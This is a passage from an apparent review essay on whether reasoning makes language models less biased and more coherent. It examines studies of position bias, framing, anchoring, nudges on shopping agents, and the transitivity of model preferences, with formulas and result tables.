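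"Calculated greed" describes the cooperation games better than the punishment games. In one punishment game, a model saw one player take points from another and could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. A purely greedy player would never pay, but DeepSeek-R1 punished the offender in all 100 trials, compared with 95 for V3. o1 punished less often than GPT-4o (59 times compared with 98), but reasoning did not reduce costly punishment in every model family.

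Calling the cooperative answer "spontaneous" adds a claim about where it comes from. In people, the supposed source is a habit of cooperating learned in everyday life. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback might play a similar role in models by rewarding helpful, cooperative answers. They also suggest that reasoning models may have inherited a competitive outlook from techniques first developed for poker programs. The first idea is easier to test, by comparing versions of a model before and after that training. The second is more speculative, because a technique designed for competition need not give a model a competitive goal.

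Response times don't support the comparison either. o1 took 25.89 seconds on average and GPT-4o took 1.85, but longer outputs take longer to generate. In people, a long delay can mean that the options seem equally good. A model produces a one-token answer in a single forward pass whether the probability of contributing is 51% or 99%, so its response time doesn't indicate how strong its preference is.

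A better test could build on the games of Krajbich and colleagues, who point out that the details of a choice should affect a deliberate response but not an automatic one. Researchers could reduce the return to each of the four players to 20 cents per dollar, so that each dollar contributed produces only 80 cents in total and leaves the group poorer. If GPT-4o, answering without written reasoning, still contributed almost every time, it would be following something like a fixed habit. If it stopped contributing, its direct answer must already take the pay-offs into account, and calling that answer intuitive would be misleading.

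The finding that people cooperate less when they reason is too uncertain to support predictions about models. Li and Shirado note that researchers still dispute it, but they present their results as a parallel to it. Even if models cooperate less when they reason, that is no evidence that people do. A firmer finding about people would also not show whether o1 kept its points because of its training or because of its written chain of thought.

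We also can't infer from a lower cooperation rate whether a model's choices have become more repeatable. Two of GPT-4o's direct answers to the public goods game would agree about 92% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²), but two answers after 15 reasoning steps would agree about 56% of the time (0.33² + 0.67²). For the DeepSeek models, agreement instead rises from about 65% for V3 to 100% for R1, which kept its points in every trial.

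## Experiments on framing, anchoring, option order and nudges in language models

If chain of thought works the way deliberation is supposed to work in people, a model that reasons more should be less affected by irrelevant details, such as which option comes first. People who call chain of thought System 2 rely on this prediction of invariance when they expect reasoning to make a model less biased. Studies published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether it holds. In one, the order of the options had almost no effect on how reasoning models chose between gambles. In another, reasoning models were no less biased than other models on questions about business decisions.

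### The pull of the first option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how strongly position affects direct answers. They gave twelve models a choice between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and a figure for how widely its returns vary, and made the model reply with one token, A or B. In some questions the two portfolios were identical. A model with no position bias would then give both letters the same probability. If P(A) and P(B) are the two probabilities, the researchers' index of symmetry is

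R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)).

An even split scores 1, and a model that is certain to pick a particular letter scores 0. Seven of the twelve models scored below 0.02, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. GPT-4o's average of 0.009 corresponds to a split of more than 99 to 1 between two copies of the same portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.836, which corresponds to 58 to 42.

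Buchanan and Foster point out that choosing the first of two identical portfolios costs an investor nothing. But the same bias toward the first option can decide a choice between portfolios that differ slightly. Suppose that coming first adds 3 to an option's score, and that one portfolio would otherwise lead by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the better portfolio 98% of the time when it comes first and leads by 4, but only 12% of the time when it comes second and trails by 2. Averaging the two leads, (4 − 2)/2, gives the real difference of 1. The researchers therefore asked their questions in both orders and used this average to estimate what each model preferred.

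A high symmetry score isn't enough to make a model good at choosing, because a model that flipped a coin would treat identical options perfectly equally and still make useless choices. Llama 3.1 8B also responded least to the portfolios' merits. A given improvement in a portfolio raised that portfolio's score by an estimated one-fortieth or so as much in Llama 3.1 8B as in Gemma 4 31B.

Adding a third option also changed the models' choices. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both others on return and risk. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. They measured the change with the index 2/(1 + e^D), where D is the size of the change in the log odds. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2, to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of about 15.

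The researchers liken these one-token answers to System 1, since the model has no chance to deliberate. Position bias fits the comparison. But after the researchers corrected for position, the models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences were rarely circular. A one-token answer can therefore closely follow the relevant features of a choice and still depend on an irrelevant one, such as position.

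### Gambles that arithmetic can settle

Some reasoning models show almost no position bias when they choose between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, and asked the models each version of a question ten times. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly the same choices whichever gamble came first. The order strongly affected the choices of four models that the researchers class as conversational: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

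A model can calculate which gamble is better in all three pairs, assuming that "better" means having the higher expected value.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

The multiplication gives the same result whichever option comes first, so a model that does it and follows the result can't show position bias. The reasoning models seem to have done something like this. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected value. The correlations were below 0.5 for the commercial conversational models and 0.14 for people.

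Ge and colleagues call the imaginary chooser rational, but preferring a certain 3,500 to an 80% chance of 5,000 is not a mistake. Standard decision theory requires consistent choices but allows any attitude to risk. The high correlations show that the reasoning models followed one particular rule, which made them invariant.

The researchers also report that reasoning models were insensitive to framing, which is harder to interpret. Their loss questions keep the same numbers but replace gains with losses, so an 80% chance of gaining 5,000 becomes an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Unlike the two versions of the disease problem, these questions describe different outcomes, and a sensible person need not treat a gain and a loss as mirror images.

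Their measure of frame consistency is 1 minus the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|, where p is the share of answers that pick a given option. A chooser therefore scores well by reversing the choice between gains and losses. Three people facing the second pair show what this rewards:

| Choice between gains | Choice between losses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on 5,000, for its higher expected value | Certain loss of 3,500, for its lower expected loss | 1 |
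| Certain 3,500, to avoid risk | Certain loss of 3,500, to avoid risk | 0 |
| Certain 3,500 | Gamble, in the hope of losing nothing | 1 |

The person in the last row shows the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky made famous as a human departure from expected value, yet is scored as fully consistent. This may help explain why people were less sensitive to gains and losses than conversational models were, a result that surprised the researchers. The results on order are better evidence about invariance, because swapping two options doesn't change the options themselves.

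In another version of the task, the models saw each gamble as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, with no stated probabilities. Choices shifted in every model, modestly for the commercial reasoning models but greatly for most of the open ones, so their invariance depended on how the information was presented. Some of the shift may be reasonable, because a list can easily make the worse gamble look better. For example, a gamble with a 33% chance of paying 100 will usually pay out between 4 and 9 times in a list of 20.

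### Requested and realised reasoning

Questions that no calculation can settle are a harder test. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) uses 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases that psychologists have documented in people. Each scenario has a plain version and a version with a detail meant to sway the answer. For anchoring, the detail is a number, which people's estimates tend to move towards even when it is irrelevant. The model answers by picking a point on a 7- or 11-point scale.

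Kraishan put each version to a model ten times and computed a bias score,

s = k × (μT − μC) / (n − 1).

Here μT is the average answer with the added detail, μC is the average without it, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers. For example, if an anchoring question has 11 options and k = 1, and the anchor raises the average answer from 5.0 to 6.6, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16. If the anchor lowered the average to 3.4 instead, the score would be −0.16. The size of the score, |s|, is the same in both cases because the answer moved equally far in response to something that should not matter.

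The study collected 12,350 answers from seven models by four developers. Kraishan mainly varied the limit on reasoning tokens, setting it at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the models used on average.

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking version | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
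| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed under every reasoning ceiling, and well under the higher ones. The service that passed requests to GPT-5.1 converts each ceiling into one of OpenAI's effort levels, and the model did the same amount of reasoning at all three positive ceilings. Plotting bias against the requested ceiling would therefore wrongly imply that GPT-5.1's reasoning increased eightfold. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even at a ceiling of zero. When the ceiling was 1,024, R1 exceeded it in 79% of its answers and Qwen3 in 52%.

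Kraishan therefore measured deliberation by the number of tokens actually generated, and discarded the answers that R1 and Qwen3 gave when the token ceiling was zero. Kraishan instead compared those two with related models that answered without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, and compared Claude and GPT-5.1 with the same weights with reasoning switched off.

Reasoning did not reduce bias. In all four families, the average |s| was slightly higher with reasoning than without it, and the pooled difference was 0.031 (95% CI −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157). This result is compatible with no difference, but it leaves little room for a benefit. Without reasoning, the average |s| was between 0.24 and 0.29 in the DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen families, so even a decrease of 0.010, the largest in the interval, would be an improvement of only about 4%.

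Bias also did not reliably fall as a model used more tokens. This is informative mainly for Claude, whose |s| stayed flat as its reasoning ranged from zero to about 800 tokens per scenario. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly with its token count, but its reasoning was effectively either off or on at one level. R1 and Qwen3 used similar numbers of tokens at every setting, so a gradual effect would have been hard to see. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so much longer reasoning remains untested.

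The score also mixes the effect of the manipulation with random variation between answers. Averages of ten answers vary by chance, so even a model that ignores the added detail will have slightly different averages for the two versions. If single answers on an 11-option scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 options, chance alone produces an average |s| of about 0.05, which is more than the pooled difference of 0.031. A reasoning model whose answers vary more from one attempt to the next could therefore look more biased without being more sensitive to the manipulation.

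### The size and the direction of framing effects

Of the biases tested, only anchoring moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's, with an average score of 0.163. Framing scored −0.336, which means that describing the options as gains or losses affected the models, but in the opposite direction from people. Confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent) also ran the opposite way in all seven models. Kraishan used only five scenarios for each bias, and so treats the reversal as established only for framing.

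The loss-aversion questions had the largest average score, −0.586, but Kraishan suggests that a chooser who maximised expected value would produce the same reversal. If so, the two versions differ in a way that matters to such a chooser, whereas the study's measure assumes they differ only in something irrelevant. A large score on these questions would then not be a failure of invariance. These five scenarios contribute roughly a third of the average |s| across all 30, so the main comparison depends partly on questions where it's unclear what an unbiased model would answer.

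Separating the size of a framing effect from its direction helps to reconcile some conflicting reports. Kraishan cites an earlier study by Knipper and others in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models. Researchers can correctly describe the same score of −0.3 as resistance if they are looking only for movement in the human direction, or as a sizeable failure if they are asking whether the wording affected the answer.

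Framing effects aren't always reversed in language models, however. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, built 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, in which someone asks whether to take a risky step. One version gives the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gives the chance of not getting it, 40%, so both describe the same outcomes. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each, and also rated how risky the step was from 1 to 5.

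The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Outright reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63%. In the most common change, which occurred in 1,301 cases, the answer was "uncertain" when the question gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. Risk ratings averaged 0.285 points higher when the question mentioned failure. One would expect a shift in the same direction in people, who tend to think better of a treatment when told it has an 80% success rate than when told it has a 20% failure rate.

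Because repeated answers can differ by chance, Zhang and colleagues reworded a smaller set of scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three of the models three times. Two answers to the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to different versions disagreed 34.3% of the time, so most of the disagreement was a failure of invariance rather than chance. GPT-5 was not one of the three models. The researchers report using a temperature of zero for every model, but GPT-5 does not accept a temperature setting, so more of its changes may be due to chance.

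Among the seven models, those that reason did not consistently change their answers less often than those that don't. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63.3% of comparisons, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, in 21.6%. But GPT-5 changed in 33.4%, more than the older GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%). Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 32.6%, although it was one of the models that barely responded to order or to gains and losses in the experiments of Ge and colleagues. A model that looks invariant on one kind of question may therefore not be invariant on another. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to compare models with reasoning on and off, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

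Rewriting the prompt reduced the framing effect more than instructing the model to correct for it. When the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the share of answers that changed between versions fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when the model answered one version repeatedly. Part of that drop is built into the method, because the versions differ little once both figures are stated in a common form. Instructing the model to work out the complementary probability and decide on that basis, as a deliberate thinker ought to do anyway, cut the share by only a third, to 22.8%.

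### Anchors, defaults and customer ratings

Kraishan tried a similar instruction on anchoring, telling the models to restate every number in the question before they answered. The anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of its original size. The change was not quite statistically significant (p = .057). Kraishan points out that this one-line instruction lowered the score when more reasoning did not, though the contrast would be more persuasive if the effect were larger.

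Reasoning had clearer effects on agents in an online shop. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents buy groceries on a simulated website. Each agent was a language model operating a web browser. It chose between two products in each of six categories, making 21,600 choices across all agents. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus a smaller model from each developer.

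The experiment tested nudges, small changes to how options appear that steer a choice without removing any option. Some agents saw one product in each category preselected. Others saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A control group saw neither. The researchers switched reasoning off for half the agents and set it to high for the rest. They also varied which product they promoted, so that agents would choose the promoted product half the time if the nudges had no effect.

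| Version of the shop | Promoted product chosen, no reasoning | Promoted product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Across the two reasoning settings, preselecting a product multiplied the odds of choosing it by 8.7, and the satisfaction label multiplied them by 37. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping a preselected product (odds ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.41 to 0.62) but raised the odds of choosing the labelled product by a factor of 1.71 (1.26 to 2.20). That increase is small in percentage points because the rate was already 96%.

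The averages combine very different results from different models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the nudge stopped working. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time with high reasoning, up from 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it every time at both settings.

Halimeh and colleagues use dual-process theory to interpret the results. They class preselection as a Type 1 nudge, because it works on people who don't stop to think, and the satisfaction label as a Type 2 nudge, because it works only on people who take in the information. They predicted that reasoning would weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen that of the label. Both predictions were correct, which counts in favour of their interpretation, since many two-system explanations are offered only after the result is known. They conclude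 that reasoning redirects outside influence rather than removing it. They use the theory as an analogy for behaviour and don't claim that the agents have two cognitive systems.

A simpler explanation is that reasoning leads an agent to rely more on information that bears on the choice. Customer satisfaction is a reason to buy one loaf of bread over another, while a box the website has already ticked is a weak one. Reasoning would therefore weaken the effect of the pre-ticked box and strengthen that of the satisfaction label, even without two types of process. On this account, following the label isn't a bias, so the prediction about invariance doesn't apply to it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing agents that the rating came from only two customers. An agent that weighs evidence should then mostly ignore the label, while one that responds to social cues as such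 should still follow it.

Their check on the labels is also inconclusive. They had the same models count letters in words, which they treat as a typical System 2 task, and accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. This shows that the setting affected the models' work, but not that an agent with reasoning switched off resembles System 1. Such an agent still had to browse the shop, make six choices and confirm them over a series of steps.

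### Why reasoning seemed to help with gambles

Ge et al. and Kraishan reach opposite conclusions about reasoning models, but they tested some of the same ones. In the gambles, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost exactly like an expected-value calculator. In the management scenarios, GPT-5.1's average |s| was 0.299 with reasoning on and 0.243 with it off. The choice of models therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, and differences between the questions probably explain much of it.

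Separate chains of thought can reach the same answer about two gambles by calculating expected value. Whatever order the model reads the gambles in, 0.8 × 5,000 is 4,000, which a chain can then compare with 3,500. There is no such calculation for deciding whether a manager should continue a project. Each chain has to choose which considerations to mention and how much weight to give them, and an irrelevant detail can influence those choices.

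Gambles with equal expected values would test this explanation. A 50% chance of 100 and a certain 50 are both worth 50 on average, so calculating expected value doesn't favor either option. If reasoning models still chose the same option in either order, they would have a stable attitude to risk. If position bias returned, the arithmetic would explain why order didn't affect their choices in the original experiment.

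The two studies also make different comparisons. Ge and colleagues mostly compared different models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, which differ in training as well as in how much they write before answering. Kraishan switched reasoning on and off in GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 without changing the weights, which is a cleaner comparison. Kraishan found no benefit from reasoning, but the models did little of it, about 117 tokens for GPT-5.1. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

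### Training against deliberation at answer time

Even where reasoning models are more invariant, the chain of thought may not be the cause. Training could have changed the model's preferences before it writes anything, or the invariance might depend on the model writing out its reasoning each time. Ge and colleagues favour the training explanation, and mathematical training in particular. Their evidence comes from pairs of open models of the same size from the same developer, one trained to reason and the other not.

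They fitted each model's choices with a formula that includes a measure of decisiveness. A score near zero means the model chooses at random, and the highest value allowed is 1,000. On gambles about gains with stated probabilities, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57 and the version trained for mathematics scored 1,000. The conversational version of Qwen3-30B scored 56 and its thinking version scored 726. For Olmo 3 7B, the conversational version scored 215 and the thinking version scored 1,000. Olmo 3's developers also released versions from the middle of training. The thinking version already scored 1,000 after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples, and the later stages made no systematic difference.

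These pairs can't separate the two explanations, because a model trained to reason usually also writes out its reasoning when it answers. For example, according to Ge and colleagues, the conversational 7B version of Olmo 3 started from the thinking version as it stood after that first stage, so both had the same early training in reasoning. After fine-tuning on conversation, the conversational version's decisiveness was only 309. The new training may have overwritten what the model had learned, or the model may have kept it but stopped writing the chain of reasoning that put it to use.

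The researchers also asked models to add either a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one to their choice. For most conversational models, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought choices closer to expected value than asking for none, and asking for a mathematical one often undid some of the gain. These results are weak evidence about the effect of explaining, because the instruction was to respond with "A" or "B" plus an explanation. If a model writes the letter first, its explanation can't affect the choice. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it.

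Buchanan and Foster provide better evidence that training alone can be enough. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between portfolios according to a set attitude to risk, then tested it on new questions, still with one-token answers. Its symmetry score for identical portfolios rose from 0.836 to 0.994 with one target attitude and 0.987 with another. It also responded far more strongly than before to differences between portfolios, so it hadn't become indifferent. The stability of its choices when a worse third option was added rose from 0.920 to 0.948 with the first target but fell to 0.800 with the second. Because the model wrote no reasoning, any gain in invariance came from the change in its weights.

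Deliberation at answer time can also matter. Changing a setting on Gemini 3.5 Flash reduced its acceptance of preselected products from 84% to 48%. Each explanation therefore has clear support from a different task, but neither result shows which one accounts for the reasoning models' behaviour with gambles.

The direct test would be to give an open reasoning model the gambles in both orders, once with its usual chain of thought and once with the answer forced into a single token, as Buchanan and Foster did with their portfolios. If the model made the same choices in both orders without a chain of thought, its training would be enough to prevent position bias. If the bias returned, the model would need the chain of thought to avoid it.

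## Experiments on whether a model's preferences fit together

A model that chooses the same option in both orders could still have circular preferences. To check for these, researchers have to compare its answers to different questions, and random variation in each answer makes that harder.

### When a cycle comes from chance

Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time, y over z 70% of the time, and x over z 40% of the time. Its more common choices form a circle, because it picks x over y, y over z, and z over x more than half the time.

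Yet each answer could still come from a ranking with no circle in it. Imagine that the model draws one of three rankings at random every time it answers:

| Ranking, best first | Chance of drawing it | x over y? | y over z? | x over z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| y, z, x | 30% | No | Yes | No |
| z, x, y | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Share of "yes" | | 70% | 70% | 40% |

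In 1785, Condorcet described the same problem in elections. Every voter can have a consistent ranking while the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In this example, 40% is the lowest possible rate of choosing x over z. If x is above y in 70% of the draws and y is above z in 70%, both are true in at least 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 of them, and every ranking where both are true also puts x above z. If the model picked x over z only 35% of the time, no mixture of rankings could explain its choices.

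Suppose the researcher removes the randomness, by setting the temperature to zero or by taking the most common of many answers. The model then picks x over y, y over z, and z over x every time. Its choices are now perfectly repeatable, with two answers to the first question always agreeing instead of 58% of the time, but they are still not coherent. No mixture of rankings can explain them any more, because the lower limit for x over z is now 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the model never picks x over z.

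Researchers therefore use tests that allow for some randomness. One such test is weak stochastic transitivity. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, the test requires P(x, z) to be at least ½ whenever P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least ½. The example fails because its likelier choices form a circle.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least as large as the larger of P(x, y) and P(y, z), so at least 70% here. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, we would expect this if the probabilities depended only on how far apart the options were on a single scale, since x is further from z than either is from y.

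In the mixture model, P(x, y) is the total probability of all the rankings that put x above y, so P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) can't exceed 1 for any three options. The example passes this test but fails weak stochastic transitivity. Conversely, a language model that always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but doesn't fit any mixture of rankings.

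### How well direct answers fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that preferences are more coherent in larger models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The prompt asked for only "A" or "B", so the models could not write out a chain of thought. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers.

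They then gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, and fitted

P(x, y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If x's average is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 76% of the time. It predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

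Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used a stricter test. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence scenes, each violating a different moral principle, and asked which was morally worse. In one scene, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team, which violates loyalty. The models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning off.

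Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups of scenes, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token instead of estimating it from repeated samples.

| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The likelier choices fit a single ranking (weak stochastic transitivity) | 36 |
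| Every choice follows a single ranking with a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| The probabilities fit some mixture of rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking. Eight sets in total did so at the 90% level, and six of them came from GPT-5.2.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the orderings were weak or unstable. But 36 out of 60 without cycles is far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices have none. The result is also closer to Mazeika and colleagues' than it looks, because each set contains 35 triples and a single cycle is enough to fail it. If 1% of triples were circular, independently of one another, only about 70% of sets would pass (0.99³⁵). The triples overlap, so this is a rough guide, but many sets can fail even when few triples are circular.

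The instability is harder to explain away. Swapping the two scenes in each question changed the ranking, or changed which choices contradicted it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming someone went from the most serious violation to the second least serious. A model can therefore make coherent choices in each order and still fail invariance, because the two sets of choices imply different rankings.

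Averaging hides the results of individual sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking in the averages matched none of the separate sets.

Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose a model's probabilities of preferring x to y, y to z and x to z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a single ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so on average the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

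Mazeika and colleagues also averaged, though only over the two orders of each question. This is a sensible way to reduce position bias, but it means their cycle rate describes an average that no single user sees.

### Whether models draw on several rankings

Few sets fitted a mixture, which Wasson and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that models draw on several moral rankings. But the test is very strict when choices are decisive. If a model picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time each, it has to pick x over z at least 98% of the time to pass. A model that did so 90% of the time would fail, although hardly anyone would call its preferences circular.

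Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about mixtures in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people in dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. The models' violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large to come from a single scale with the same kind of random noise on every item.

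This doesn't rule out a single ranking with unequal noise. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and that x's utility has a standard deviation of 3 while the other two hardly vary. The model then picks y over z nearly always but x over z only 75% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the only ranking is x, y, z. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows such violations because it gives each outcome its own spread.

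Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture in which the model first draws one of several sets of scores. With probability α it ignores them and picks at random. Otherwise it favours the option with the higher score, so that if θx and θy are the two scores, the chance of choosing x is

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(θy − θx)).

The mixture often predicted choices about unseen pairs better than a single set of scores did. It helped most with half-lives and moral dilemmas, and little or not at all with jokes and populations.

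The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they set different standards. A mixture of rankings can predict better than a single ranking without fitting the probabilities exactly. Chawla and colleagues also collected answers using four wordings and both orders, so some of the rankings they found may be specific to particular wordings.

A model whose choices fit a mixture of rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its estimated rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. City populations have only one correct order, so this mixture reflects confusion about a fact. A similar mixture in moral choices could also come from confusion, and the choices alone wouldn't show whether it did.

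### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether written reasoning helps, which the work above did not, by comparing six models with reasoning off and on. It used statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, by changing one feature. For example, a ladder might run from a deep recession to a mild one.

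Claude Opus 4.6 generated the new versions, and people revised some of them. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check the 146 ladders and kept 100. To be kept, a ladder had to pass several tests, including one in which GPT-5.5 had to put all seven shuffled versions back in the intended order.

The models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements on other subjects. Someone who prefers a mild recession to a deep one should choose the mild one over any third outcome at least as often. For each ladder and fixed statement, the share of choices in which the model picks the ladder's version should never fall from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity. Shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass, but if the fifth share is 0.48, below the fourth, the whole curve fails.

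Each model produced 3,000 curves, one for each combination of 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements. The researchers asked about every pair 20 times, ten in each order. They also tested whether each curve had a statistically reliable upward trend.

| Reasoning off → on | Curves that never fall | Curves with a reliable upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
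| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

The large gains in the GPT-5.4 family are the best evidence so far that reasoning can make preferences more coherent. Of the other three models, two gained little and GLM got worse.

A model can score low on this test and still tell better from worse. When the standard GPT-5.4 compared two versions from the same ladder without reasoning, it chose the better one 99% of the time. It went wrong when it compared them with something unrelated. The test also magnifies small faults, because a single dip in six steps fails the whole curve. If the steps were independent, a rise from 41.3% to 58.6% would mean that each step kept the right order about 91% of the time instead of 86%.

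Reasoning lowered the figure in the last column for all six models. A model that always preferred curing a disease to any of the seven recessions would produce a flat curve, which scores perfectly on monotonicity because it never falls, but has no upward trend. That preference may be quite reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the model ranks recessions consistently. Reasoning could therefore raise the main score partly by making more comparisons one-sided.

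Flatter curves probably aren't the whole explanation. Ajayi and colleagues tested how well a version's place on its ladder helped predict choices on pairs they had left out. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a formula gives a higher probability to a choice the model made than to one it didn't. They shuffled the places and repeated the test. The gap between the real and shuffled scores grew from 0.24 to 0.26 for Nano and from 0.18 to 0.22 for the standard model, but fell slightly for Mini, from 0.26 to 0.25. If reasoning had only flattened the curves, a version's place should have become less useful for prediction.

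The comparison also changed more than the reasoning setting. The prompt told the models to reply with only "A" or "B" when reasoning was off, but to take their time and reason first when it was on. The researchers also list an output limit of 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning on, compared with 3,000 for the others.

Some responses may have hit that limit before reaching an answer, and Ajayi and colleagues left out answers they couldn't read. If the missing answers were mostly to hard comparisons, leaving them out would make preferences look more coherent than they are. Running the standard model cost nearly ten times as much with reasoning on, which suggests it did write more. The number of reasoning tokens actually used and the share of missing answers would show whether the limit mattered.

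### Differences between topics and model sizes

Reasoning helped more on some topics than on others. For the standard GPT-5.4, monotonicity rose from 56% to 90% on statements about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data about subjects such as religion and personal freedom. However, the religion figures are weak evidence because only one religion ladder survived the checks, and the rise from 7% to 10% is a change from two curves to three out of 30. Personal freedom had three ladders, and life and species had four.

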